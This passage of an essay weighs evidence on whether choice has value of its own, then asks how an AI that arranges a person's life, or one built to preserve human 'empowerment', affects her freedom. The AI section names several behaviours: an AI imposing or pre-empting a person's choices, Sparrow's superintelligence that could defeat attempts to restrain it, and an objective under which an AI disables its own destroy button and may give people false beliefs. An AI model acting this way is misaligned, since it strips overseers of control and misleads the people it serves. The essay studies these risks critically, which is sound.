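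Ferreira and colleagues rely partly on the very bad hospital to rule out instrumental explanations. A slightly worse hospital might be useful if it were closer to home or the others were full, but hardly anyone would want one that scored 20 per cent for staff and 30 per cent for comfort. By their test, 49 per cent of the relevant answers in this comparison showed intrinsic value. However, the test also counts people who thought the *smaller* plan was both freer and better, and the published figures imply that they made up at least a quarter of that 49 per cent. Those people may have thought that a bad hospital only gives a patient the chance to make a mistake. Even so, nearly a quarter of all participants preferred the plan with the very bad hospital, and their preference is hard to explain by anything the hospital could do for a patient.

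Ferreira and colleagues also worked out which of 23 ranking rules best fitted each participant's answers. Rules that mainly count options best fitted 68 per cent of participants when they judged freedom, but only 16 per cent when they judged which plan was better. In judging plans, another 37 per cent fitted rules based mainly on the best option, and 16 per cent fitted rules based on what a reasonable person might prefer. Pattanaik and Xu's "naive" rule therefore seems to describe quite well what people mean by freedom of choice, though not what they think makes a plan good. But many participants rejected its first axiom, that all sets with a single option offer the same freedom. When each man had only one hospital available and one man's was much better, 42 per cent said that he had more freedom.

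The survey's main weakness is that participants judged plans for strangers and had nothing at stake. They may have assumed that the two men would enjoy having a choice, which would be an instrumental reason to give them one. They also answered the question about freedom shortly before saying which plan was better, which may have made freedom seem more important. Ferreira and colleagues accept both points and interpret the answers mainly as views about policy.

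Patients who face the decision themselves also say they value having a choice. The King's Fund, a British health think tank, surveyed patients in four areas of England, and most said having a choice of hospital was important to them. Most still went to their local hospital, and few looked up published information about quality. They may value having alternatives for its own sake, or they may just want to be able to go elsewhere if the local hospital gets worse.

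### Paying to keep a decision

People can tell a researcher that choice matters without giving anything up to have it. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) tested whether people would give up money for control. Each participant looked briefly at quiz questions for herself and for an anonymous partner, and estimated how likely each person was to answer correctly. In a series of bets, she then chose whether a $20 prize would depend on her own answer to one question or her partner's answer to another.

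Participants bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent of these choices. If they had cared only about money, they would have done so in 56.4 per cent, given their own estimates of their chances. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of her expected earnings. Overconfidence can't explain the difference, because the comparison already uses each person's own estimate.

Participants varied widely around the average. In the working-paper version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) report that the most common premium was zero. Just over a quarter of participants would pay to rely on themselves, and some preferred to rely on their partner. A policy based on the assumption that everyone wants control would therefore be wrong about many people.

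Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a more elaborate method with participants in Switzerland. One player, the principal, could keep the right to run a risky project or hand it to another player, the agent. Whoever held the right picked one of two projects and chose how much effort to make. More effort cost more and made success more likely. The principal also stated the minimum effort she required from the agent before handing over the right. If the agent made exactly that effort, the principal should not mind who decided.

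In the second part of the experiment, the principal puts a price on a series of lotteries. Without telling her, the experimenters have built these from her earlier answers. One lottery has the payoffs and probabilities she faced when she kept the decision, and another has those she faced at the point where she would just have delegated. If she cared only about money, she should price the two equally. If she prices the delegation lottery higher, keeping the decision must have been worth something to her beyond the money.

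Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, give an example. Suppose that a principal would make enough effort for a 50 per cent chance of success, and would delegate to an agent whose effort gave at least a 40 per cent chance. Her two lotteries are then:

- **Keeping the decision:** a 50 per cent chance of 195 points, otherwise 75.
- **Delegating:** a 40 per cent chance of 190 points, otherwise 100.

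If she prices the first at 140 points and the second at 160, then making the decision herself was worth 20 points to her.

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux repeated the experiment in France and Japan and found that people there, as in Switzerland, put a positive value on keeping the decision. To find out why, they ran one version in which a computer program replaced the agent, and another in which the program decided on behalf of a person who did nothing. A principal who plays only against a program can't be seeking power over anyone or avoiding dependence on another person's decision. Neither motive made a significant difference, and the only one that did was self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision.

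This is a problem for using these experiments to support Pettit. If people mainly disliked being in someone else's power, they should have cared less about keeping the decision when the alternative was a program. But the experiment involved a single decision with a stranger, which is very different from living for years under a master. Another experiment also had a different result. According to Ferreira and colleagues, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2017) found that people would pay to stop others from interfering with their payoffs, but not for power.

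Neri and Rommeswinkel also compared people who could choose between two alternatives with people who had only one, and found no sign that people valued the extra alternative. This comparison is closer to Sen's shrinking budget set than the other experiments are. In those experiments, the same options exist whether a participant keeps the decision or gives it away, so she can only be paying to decide. They are good evidence that some people value control, but they don't test whether people value alternatives they would never choose.

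### Keeping a decision from an algorithm

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, studied whether people would let an algorithm decide for them. Fifty participants chose between pairs of coloured shapes. In some rounds, the right shape won them £10, and in others the wrong shape lost them £10. The experimenters told them to look for rules for which shapes were better, but there were none, so participants were right half the time.

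After practising, participants could either choose a shape themselves or leave the choice to an "artificial advisor", which they knew was an algorithm. They saw its success rate and fee before deciding. Delegating would have paid better in half of the rounds, but participants delegated in only 29 per cent. They chose for themselves in almost half of the rounds in which delegating would have paid better, and delegated in about 5 per cent of those in which choosing would have paid better.

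In the rounds with prizes, a participant choosing for herself could expect to win £5. The average participant was equally likely to choose or delegate only when delegating offered an expected £8.15, so she would have been slightly more likely to choose for herself than to use a free advisor that was right 80 per cent of the time. Overconfidence explained some of this £3.15 premium for choosing, since participants thought on average that they were right 57 per cent of the time. After allowing for that, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still found a premium of £2.50, and one of £3.53 in the rounds with losses.

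Participants also estimated quite accurately how often they had made the right decision about delegating. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that participants knowingly gave up money. That may be true, but people can know roughly how many mistakes they have made without knowing which decisions were mistaken. Participants also never saw the outcomes in this part of the experiment, so some may have doubted that the advisors' success rates were as high as stated.

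The experiment suggests that people want control even where the best philosophical reasons for valuing it are absent. Participants paid to choose between meaningless shapes, which is surprising because picking a blue triangle doesn't develop a person's judgement, the way Mill wanted choices to, or express anything about her, the way choosing a present does in Scanlon's example.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that because people usually get results that suit them better when they choose for themselves, they may have come to find choosing rewarding and to seek it even when it no longer helps. A preference with that origin can be genuine, and a desire-satisfaction theorist would count it. But the explanation should worry defenders of intrinsic value, because the preference would be poor evidence that choosing is good for people apart from its results. People would have it whether or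 not choosing had that further value.

People may feel that a decision is theirs even if they make only part of it. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), who found that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted outcomes far better than they could, unless they were allowed to adjust the predictions slightly. If this is typical, people could get most of an algorithm's benefits and still have some say. It would also mean that how often people refuse to delegate a whole decision is a poor measure of how much control they want.

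### When people want fewer options

*Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023), a working-paper version of the hospital study, describes two other experiments in which people preferred less choice. Toussaert (2018) let participants choose which options they would have later, and more than a quarter preferred to remove tempting ones. Le Lec and Tarroux (2020) found that people valued a set of options less than they valued their favourite option in it. Under the indirect utility rule, the set should be worth the same as the favourite option, and if choice had a positive value of its own, the set should be worth more.

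Participants in Toussaert's experiment were much like someone who leaves her credit card at home before going shopping because she expects either to give in or to find resisting unpleasant. She could still value choice in itself, as long as she thinks facing the temptation is worse than losing the choice.

Le Lec and Tarroux's result is harder to reconcile with the hospital survey, where many people thought a plan was better with an extra hospital that nobody needed. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that people in the earlier experiment feared picking the wrong option. They also point out that those people were limiting their own options, whereas the insurance plans limited what Mr Green and Mr Yellow could do. This difference matters because someone who picks a short menu for herself has still made a choice. People may also be keener on choice for strangers than for themselves, since they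 don't have to make the strangers' choices.

Having many options can discourage people from choosing any of them, even without temptation. In a study from 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a jam-tasting stall in a Californian grocery shop. About 30 per cent of the shoppers who stopped at the stall went on to buy a jar when it had six jams, but only 3 per cent did when it had 24. Psychologists call this effect choice overload.

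Later research suggests that the jam study's result was far from typical. In 2010, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect of about zero, although individual results varied widely. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman found that large selections do cause problems in some conditions, such as when options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want. People who already know what they want can presumably ignore the other options.

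Choice overload is consistent with the hospital survey, in which no plan had more than three hospitals. A second hospital gives a patient a decision to make, while a shopper who already has 23 jams to choose from gains little from a 24th except more to read. Shoppers who leave without buying may also be no worse off, since some of them may have saved money by not buying jam they didn't need.

People are also more willing to give up a decision when they expect to make it badly. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* found that people who were poor at making decisions gave up their freedom of choice to coercive leaders in exchange for economic security. Others may hand over a decision because they don't want to be responsible for it. The model in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* allows for this by treating delegation as a possible benefit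 as well as a possible drawback. Gerald Dworkin described this burden of responsibility when he discussed parents who have to decide about a prenatal test.

### Differences between cultures

In the hospital survey, participants in the ten countries gave broadly similar answers. After adjusting for characteristics such as age and education, Ferreira and colleagues estimated that an average participant would favour freedom over quality from 2.9 times in France to 4.0 times in Turkey. These results don't fit the common belief that valuing choice is mainly a Western habit.

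In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz measured how much people in nine countries preferred to make their own choice when doing so had no instrumental value. The preference was widespread but much stronger in some countries than in others. Within countries, it was stronger among people who cared more about self-reliance and personal identity. Between countries, it seemed to be correlated with "power distance", the extent to which people accept unequal power, but not with individualism. With only nine countries, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

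Iyengar and Lepper found in 1999 that when people don't choose for themselves, it can matter a great deal who chooses for them. They gave word puzzles to Anglo-American and Asian-American children aged seven to nine. Some children chose which puzzles to do, and others heard that the experimenter or their mother had chosen for them. The Anglo-American children worked hardest on puzzles they had chosen, while the Asian-American children worked hardest on those they thought their mothers had chosen.

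The Asian-American children cared who decided, since they were less motivated when a stranger chose for them. They seem to have treated their mother's choice as something to live up to. Effort on a puzzle is only a rough guide to how well a child's life is going, but the experiment counts against the idea that everyone does best by choosing alone. This would trouble Raz less than Hurka, because Raz thought that how much people need autonomy depends on the society they live in.

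### Whether people who choose live better

People can benefit from choosing even when the result is the same. The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer use the term "procedural utility" for the satisfaction people get from how a decision is made, rather than from its result. They compared Swiss cantons, which give citizens different powers to propose laws and demand referendums. People in cantons where citizens had stronger powers reported being more satisfied with their lives, and the difference was larger for citizens than for foreign residents, who lived under the same policies but couldn't vote.

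Better policies alone can't easily explain why citizens benefited more than foreigners. Actual control over the results can't easily explain it either, because a single vote hardly ever decides a referendum. Citizens may enjoy taking part or feel that the authorities respect them. But foreigners also differ from citizens in other ways, and they may gain less from policies that citizens designed for themselves.

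In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on people without paid jobs to find out what might happen if AI made many jobs unnecessary. Unemployment usually lowers life satisfaction and damages mental health by more than the loss of income explains, but most retired people are satisfied with their lives. Chan and colleagues think one important reason for the difference is that retirement is often voluntary and unemployment is not.

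Researchers find the same contrast among retired people. Between 20 and 30 per cent of workers describe their retirement as forced, for example by illness or job loss. People who retired voluntarily report better physical and mental health than those who didn't, even after researchers allow for differences in health, income and type of job.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of having a choice from the effect of getting what one wants, because people who retire voluntarily usually wanted to stop working and people who are forced out usually wanted to continue. To separate the two, researchers would need to study people whose employers dismissed them just when they were about to leave anyway. They would be in a similar position to Kim, who wanted to stay at home on the day the thugs ordered him to.

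Research on mothers suggests that getting what one wants matters more than having a choice. In a study that Chan and colleagues cite, mothers' well-being depended mainly on whether their situation matched their wishes. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, worse even than those who would rather have been at home but worked because they needed the money. The study doesn't show that mothers who had the life they wanted would have been worse off without other options.

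Social expectations also explain part of the difference between unemployment and retirement. Chan and colleagues describe a German study in which unemployed people's life satisfaction rose significantly when they reached retirement age and officially became retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. Other people no longer expected them to have a job, but they had gained no new choice about whether to work. In a British study, unemployment was less damaging to people if their partner or many of their neighbours of the same sex were also unemployed.

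The evidence is clearer that alternatives protect people when things go wrong. According to Chan and colleagues, women with their own income are more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to divorce if they are satisfied. Women who divorce after 50 see their standard of living fall by 45 per cent on average, compared with 21 per cent for men, partly because many gave up paid work to bring up children. A happily married woman therefore has a good reason to want her own income, even if she never uses it to leave. But the research doesn't compare happily married women who could afford to leave with equally happy women who couldn't, which is the comparison that would bear on Sen's claim.

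Citizens of the Gulf states have experienced something like the rule of Pettit's generous potentate. For decades, their governments gave many of them secure, well-paid jobs. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries are happier than private ones, and that young people in the Gulf have often preferred waiting for a government job to taking a private one. When oil prices fell in the 2010s, some governments cut subsidies on necessities, and the authorities often repressed public protest. Many citizens had lived well under the old arrangement, but they had little power to preserve it.

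## An AI that secures good functionings and takes the choice away

The Gulf governments gave many citizens good jobs but left most other decisions to them. A capable enough AI could arrange far more of a person's life, and might do it better than she would. In November 2026, Axios reported that AI leaders disagreed about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any human.

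Suppose that Nadia is healthy, has a comfortable home and works as a vet in a small town. Call this life x. Two other lives are possible for her: y, teaching in a city, which many people would find just as good, and z, a job that would ruin her health. If she could choose freely, her option set S would be {x, y, z}. In each of the following versions she ends up with x and enjoys it equally:

1. The AI imposes x because it judges that x is good for her. It would have done so whatever she wanted.
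2. The AI anticipates her choice. It works out correctly that she would choose x and arranges it without asking. If she would have chosen y or z, it would have arranged that instead.
3. The AI arranges x as a default, and she can switch to y or z.
4. The AI acts as her delegate. She has told it to make these decisions for her, and she can take the authority back.
5. The AI guards her against bad decisions. She chooses x herself, but if she had chosen z, the AI would have stopped her.

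Some functionings can't be part of x in all five versions. An AI could move Nadia next door to people she likes, but it couldn't force a real friendship on her. So no AI could give her every good functioning and leave her nothing to choose. The case has to be about functionings such as health, housing and skilled work, which other people can secure for her.

The table compares each version with Nadia choosing x from S for herself. Under refined functionings, "loss" means her record is no longer x/S. Whether that makes her life worse depends on whether the missing alternatives, or the choosing, had value for her.

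| What the AI does | Achieved functionings | Refined functionings | Effective freedom | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Imposes x** | No loss | Loss | Loss, even if she wanted x | Loss |
| **Anticipates her choice** | No loss | Loss (disputed) | No loss | Loss |
| **Sets a default** | No loss | No loss, if she can really switch | No loss, unless she stays out of habit | Depends on whether the AI could ignore her |
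| **Acts as her delegate** | No loss | No loss, if she can withdraw in time | No loss, if it does what she would wish | Depends on whether the AI could ignore her |
| **Guards against bad decisions** | No loss | Loss of z only | Disputed | Loss, unless she can contest its judgement |

### The disputed verdicts

For Sen, respecting a person's effective freedom requires those in control to do what she would choose, and to do so because she would choose it. An AI that imposes x on Nadia fails this requirement even if she wanted x all along. It would have given her x even if she had wanted to teach, so she got what she wanted by luck.

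The anticipating AI is harder to classify. Option y was arguably open to Nadia, like the treatment for Sen's unconscious patient, since she would have had it if she had wanted it. But the patient's doctors had no way to ask her, whereas the AI could have asked Nadia and didn't. Strictly speaking, x/S means choosing x from S, and Nadia chose nothing. Someone who agrees with Scanlon will think the lack of choice matters a great deal for her career, which she may want to reflect her own judgement, and very little for her groceries.

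An AI can also anticipate her choice only if there is a fact about what she would choose, and there may be no such fact if x and y are as hard to rank as nursing and playing the cello. An AI that picked x in that case would be imposing it on her, however well it knew her.

Whether a default or a delegate takes the choice away depends on how hard it is to change course. If Nadia can move to the city within a few months of deciding to, y is open to her. But if the AI has handled every application, contract and move for twenty years, she may no longer know how to begin, and y may be open only in name. She might also have preferred y from the start and never got round to switching. A delegate is less of a problem if it carries out a plan she made, as a rich woman's staff do when she decides for herself how to live. Not everyone would want a delegate, since many participants in the delegation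 experiments kept decisions for themselves even when handing them to an algorithm would have paid better.

The guardian resembles Frankfurt's Black, who never has to intervene. Nadia decides for her own reasons and gets what she chose, so Sen could say that her effective freedom is intact. Pettit would disagree, because she would not have got z if she had preferred it. Her record is x/{x, y}, and people who count only alternatives worth considering will think the loss of z harmless. But if the AI also thought badly of city life, her record would be x/{x}. So the guardian's effect on her choices depends on how much it would block, which she might never find out.

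A guardian need not dominate Nadia. Lifeguards can stop people from swimming in dangerous water, but they work under rules that the public can change. An AI would be in a similar position if it enforced limits that she had set for herself or could challenge in court. An AI that alone decided what counted as a bad decision would dominate her even if it never blocked anything.

### Would a friendly AI still be a master?

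Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's idea to a superintelligent AI that cares about people. On Pettit's account, power over others is compatible with their freedom only if they can contest how it is used. Citizens can do this because, as a last resort, they can overthrow a government that won't listen. Sparrow argues that people could not overthrow a superintelligent AI, because it could defeat any attempt to restrain it. It might consult them about everything and do exactly as they asked, but only for as long as it wanted to.

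Sparrow thinks the AI would have to be incapable of acting against people's interests, even if it were guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and points out that permanently fixing its motives would be dangerous if its idea of our interests were slightly wrong.

If Sparrow is right, the default and the delegate fail the test of non-domination whenever the AI is strong enough to ignore an instruction. Nadia could then switch or withdraw only because the AI let her.

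In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) replies that an all-powerful and perfectly good God could also interfere in people's choices, and that nobody could remove God from power. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, and anyone who hopes that God does exist should reject one of its premises. Luck also questions whether built-in limits would stop an AI from being a real agent, since most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

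According to Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, Luck concludes that losing some freedom need not be bad if the agent reducing it would leave people as free as possible while keeping the ability to step in for good reasons. This doesn't change the last column of the table, because Luck disputes whether being dominated would be bad, not whether it would happen. A believer could also consistently think that God's existence is good on the whole but has a downside. God is good by definition, whereas people would have to establish that an AI was good before they gave it such power.

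The company that runs the AI may also have power over Nadia. A provider of AI companions can alter them for millions of users with one change of policy. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) argues that users' lack of control over such changes meets Pettit's conditions for arbitrary interference. Even if an AI obeyed Nadia's every instruction, the provider could remove her power to overrule it in the next update. She would need legal rights against the company as well as a switch on the machine.

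### Worse off than what?

Someone can be better off than she was and still worse off than she might have been. Suppose that Nadia used to make her own decisions and ended up with functionings worth 6. Suppose also that x is worth 9 and that having a choice adds 2. (These numbers are invented, and a fixed amount for choice is a simplification.)

| | Functionings | Choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
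| **Before the AI** | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| **The AI imposes x** | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| **She chooses x herself** | 9 | 2 | 11 |

By imposing this life, the AI has made her better off by 1, but she is 2 short of what she would have if she had chosen it herself. If choice were worth 4, her old life would total 10 and the AI would have made her worse off. She is worse off than she would be with x and a choice if choice has any value of its own, but she is worse off than before only if the value of the choice she lost is greater than everything she gained.

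Which comparison matters in practice depends on what Nadia would choose. If she would choose x, the AI could have brought about the best row by letting her choose, and it gained nothing by removing the alternatives. If she would choose z, letting her choose would instead lead to ruined health with a choice. Complaining that she lacks x/S is then beside the point, because nobody could have given it to her without first changing her mind.

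Taking the choice away can therefore improve someone's functionings only if she would otherwise choose worse, and in that case the fair comparison is with the worse life she would have chosen. But an AI that understands her situation well enough to know that z would ruin her health could probably explain this to her, and most people who understood it would choose something else. Some of those who still choose z will be like Daniel, who neglected his diabetes, and an AI that overruled them might wrong them even if it left them better off.

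### Three replies on the AI's behalf

One reply is that AI will give people more options than they have ever had. It could cure illnesses, teach skills and do tedious work, and a woman who no longer gets migraines can do many things she couldn't do before. This is a good reason to welcome an AI that sets defaults or acts as a delegate, but it doesn't justify one that imposes its choices. Nadia might be healthy and skilled enough for a hundred jobs, but if the AI will let her do only one, her capability set contains only that one. In Nussbaum's terms, the AI would have improved her internal capabilities but removed her combined capabilities to do the other jobs.

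Another reply is that Nadia is content. That settles the matter for a hedonist and nearly settles it on a desire-satisfaction theory. The usual doubt about such contentment is that people get used to having no choice. An AI adds a further doubt, because it may have caused her to want what she has. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, describes how someone discussing a political question might feel unconscious pressure to adopt a view about whether economic needs should override environmental protection. The study argues that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good.

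The anticipating AI is most open to this objection. It can make its predictions come true by learning what Nadia wants, or by getting her to want what it was going to provide. She would be equally satisfied in both cases, and the AI would have an equally good record of giving people what they would have chosen. Pettit's prisoner, by contrast, taught himself to like prison. Parents and friends also shape what people want, so influence alone doesn't make contentment worthless as evidence. But Nadia's contentment is much weaker evidence if it was produced by the AI whose conduct we are judging.

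The third reply is that a choice among inferior options is worth little. If the AI has found the best life for Nadia, she could only use a choice to make a mistake. Many people would agree about z, just as many saw no benefit in adding a very bad hospital to an insurance plan. But y isn't inferior in that way, and an AI that can provide one excellent life can presumably provide several. The reply supports removing terrible options, as the guardian does, but not leaving only one good option. It also assumes that the value of choosing comes from the quality of the alternatives. If Nadia wants to decide on her work herself, the AI can't give her that by picking the best job for her.

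### AI that aims at people's options

In all five versions, an AI tries to bring about or avoid particular outcomes for Nadia. Researchers have also tried building AI that increases what people can bring about for themselves. *AvE* (2020), short for "Assistance via Empowerment", describes an assistant that doesn't know where a person wants to go but clears a path so that she can get there herself.

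The underlying measure, empowerment, dates from 2005. As Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, define it, a person's empowerment is:

C = max I(a ; s′), over all the ways she might choose her actions.

Here a stands for her next few actions and s′ for the state of the world afterwards. Their mutual information, I(a ; s′), measures in bits how far her actions determine what happens. If Nadia can press any of four buttons, and each reliably leads to a different life, her empowerment is 2 bits, because log₂ 4 = 2. If all four buttons lead to x, her empowerment is zero, however good x is. An AI that imposed x would therefore get the lowest possible score, and so would one that anticipated her choice, if nothing she did could change its prediction.

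Finding the maximum is difficult in realistic settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces it with "effective" empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves:

E = the expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s⁺), added up over every time t.

Here s⁺ is a future state of the world, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later moments less weight. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an assistant that increases effective empowerment also guarantees the person a minimum level of success on average. One assumption is that the goals she might have are spread evenly over all possible states of the world, but real people's goals aren't spread this way.

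Effective empowerment also doesn't capture the loss that Sen cares about. If Kim stays at home every Sunday, his actions carry no information, so the measure is zero whether or not there are thugs outside. Under the original definition, his empowerment falls when the thugs arrive, because that definition covers everything he might do.

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to a language model that helps programmers. When a programmer is writing something predictable, her actions determine little, so the assistant should write it for her and stop when she has a real decision to make. They trained the assistant to suggest the longest continuation to which another language model assigned a high enough probability. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a conventional one 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often, although it made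 38 per cent fewer. With simulated programmers, the method raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192 per cent compared with a standard fine-tuned model.

The results are encouraging, but the assistant stops where a model is uncertain, which may not be where the person wants to decide. A man's wedding speech might be quite predictable, and he might still want to write it himself. As the model gets better at predicting people, the assistant leaves them less to decide. If the model could predict a whole program, the assistant would suggest all of it, anticipating the programmer's choices, though she could still reject them.

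Increasing one person's options can also reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates a user and a bystander who move around a grid while an assistant shifts boxes to help the user. Depending on the conditions, the assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts. The paper also explains why checking which states are still reachable isn't enough. A bystander may end up in a place she likes because someone else brings it about, while nothing she does makes a difference. This is the distinction between effective freedom and control, and the paper's measure detects only the loss of control.

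### An objective based on Sen

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, took the capability approach as their inspiration. They measure a person's power by the goals she could attain:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, added up over every possible goal g.

C(g) is the probability that she would attain g if she wanted it, with a deduction for delay. The exponent ζ, with a suggested value of 2, is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more. Someone who is sure to attain whichever of two goals she wants then has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of attaining any one of four goals has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

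A person who can achieve each of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so in this case the measure ranks sets exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule does. It therefore has the same weakness, since z adds as much to Nadia's power as y does. Heitzig and Potham weighted goals equally so that the AI would not need to know what anyone wants, but they suggest that a later version could give more weight to goals a person is likely to have.

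They also combine people's power in a way that protects those who have least. On a moderate setting, if two people can each choose between two goals they are sure to achieve, nothing the AI does for one can make up for leaving the other with a single goal. On a stronger setting, even unlimited gains for three others can't make up for that loss. An AI with this objective would have a powerful reason not to impose x on Nadia.

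Heitzig and Potham derive several kinds of behaviour from the objective. Because people make more mistakes when they have more options, the AI would limit how many it offers. About six is best for someone of middling reliability (2 on their scale). The AI would also ask for confirmation of important orders. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1 per cent. Asking her to confirm once then raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96 under their formula, and asking a second time lowers it slightly.

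The AI would usually let people pause it, unless they relied on it heavily or would pause it too often. But for most settings it would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. An AI built to protect people's options could thus deny them the option that Sparrow thinks their freedom depends on. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might one day start acting at random or against people, which would give it a reason to reduce their dependence on it. They also acknowledge that the AI might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another if that helped people attain their goals.

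### Why promises look like losses

Suppose Nadia could live in any of four towns, and then promises her father that she will stay near him while he is ill. Her power over where she lives was 2 bits. If she will keep the promise whatever else she comes to want, it is now zero, the same as if the AI had locked her in. If she would leave as soon as she felt like it, her power hasn't changed, but she hasn't really committed herself. The measure can't show both that the promise binds her and that she has lost nothing by making it.

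Marrying, having a child, training for one career and spending money also close off options. In a comment on the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Charlie Steiner objected that an AI trying to empower him would want him to accumulate resources and never spend them. The essay's author accepted that a long-term view favours saving. He suggested making the AI discount the future as much as people do, and relying on what it has learned about human values for the short term. That would help, but giving people options would no longer be the AI's only aim.

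Defenders of option-based objectives can point out that commitments often increase what people can do. Someone who binds herself not to take an addictive drug may keep many more options over her lifetime. Other people's promises help too. For example, Nadia can travel if a friend has agreed to look after her dog. The AI's own promises have the same effect. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives the example of a person who has two buttons for controlling a robot but doesn't know what they do. Once the robot commits to doing task A when she presses one and task B when she presses the other, she can get whichever she wants.

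None of this covers Nadia's promise to her father, which she makes for his sake and which leaves her with fewer options while he is ill. An AI with Heitzig and Potham's objective wouldn't forbid the promise. They show that the AI would eventually carry out even an irreversible order, because being able to give such orders is part of a person's power. But it would have a reason to delay both the promise and her wedding, since she keeps her options until it obeys.

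As Wall argued, people need to be able to close off options to lead lives of their own. To help them do so, an AI has to distinguish the restrictions someone has reason to want from those she doesn't, and it can't do that by looking only at which states she can reach.

Appointing an AI as one's delegate is a restriction of this kind, at least for a time. An assistant designed to preserve people's agency might refuse the role and so overrule the person's own choice. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well AI assistants support human agency, reports signs of a tension between supporting agency and training assistants to follow instructions. It also notes that some users may prefer assistants that score lower.

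### What a welfare theorem can say about autonomy

Economists usually use the First Welfare Theorem to judge whether markets serve people well. Under this theorem, a competitive market that meets certain conditions reaches a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that the theorem assumes people make their own choices and machines are only tools. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could make both assumptions false.

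Perrier therefore lets a person's welfare depend on her rights to choose and on the institutions around her, as well as on the goods she has. He proves that a market equilibrium is still efficient in this wider sense if seven conditions hold:

1. It is settled in advance whose welfare counts.
2. Every right that affects welfare has a price, or institutions assign or protect it.
3. An AI that acts for someone has the same objective as she does, or the cost of any difference enters her budget in a way that corrects its choices.
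4. Nobody can manipulate other people's beliefs or preferences without paying for it or answering to a regulator.
5. Buyers can verify what they are getting and who is liable for it.
6. Everyone takes prices as given and picks the best bundle they can afford.
7. A slightly different bundle would always make a person slightly better off.

The proof follows the usual one. If a different outcome were better for someone, her bundle in it would have to cost more than she spends now, or she would already have bought it. For everyone else, a bundle at least as good must cost at least as much as they spend now. At current prices, the whole outcome would therefore cost more than anything the economy can produce, so it isn't feasible.

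Perrier also gives a limit on how badly a delegate can do. If the AI's valuation of each bundle is always within 1 point of Nadia's, the bundle it picks is at most 2 points worse for her than the best she could afford, because it can overrate its own pick by up to 1 point and underrate the best one by up to 1. Nadia can use this limit to decide how far to trust a delegate with her shopping. But the limit covers only the value of the bundles, so it can't show whether she loses anything by not picking for herself.

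Perrier assumes that autonomy is part of welfare, based on work by Sen, Raz and others, and the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem also compares only outcomes with the same institutions and protected rights. A society in which nobody had the right to refuse an AI's decisions could therefore satisfy all seven conditions, since the theorem doesn't compare it with one where people have that right. If a condition fails, the market may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Perrier's result is most useful as a list of things that could go wrong. Of these, he thinks manipulation and unfaithful delegates are the most distinctive of AGI.

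### Whose choices?

UNDP, the organisation that did most to spread the capability approach, has put choice at the centre of its thinking about AI. Its *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), subtitled *A matter of choice*, describes a world with AI as "flush with choices" and treats making those choices as both part of human development and a means to it. According to the report, future development depends less on what AI can do than on how people decide to use it. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, likewise wants policymakers to consider what AI adds to people's capabilities and opportunities, as well as its risks.

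Sen's capability set belongs to one person, but whole societies make many of the decisions that UNDP has in mind. Juan Grigera, who studies technology and development at King's College London, objects that the report passes over this difference. In *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026), he credits the report with denying that technology simply arrives and remakes the world, but argues that its use of "we" conceals who decides. A worker dismissed by an algorithm had no part in choosing it. By the report's own figures, one company makes 92 per cent of the chips used to train AI, and three companies provide 67 per cent of cloud computing.

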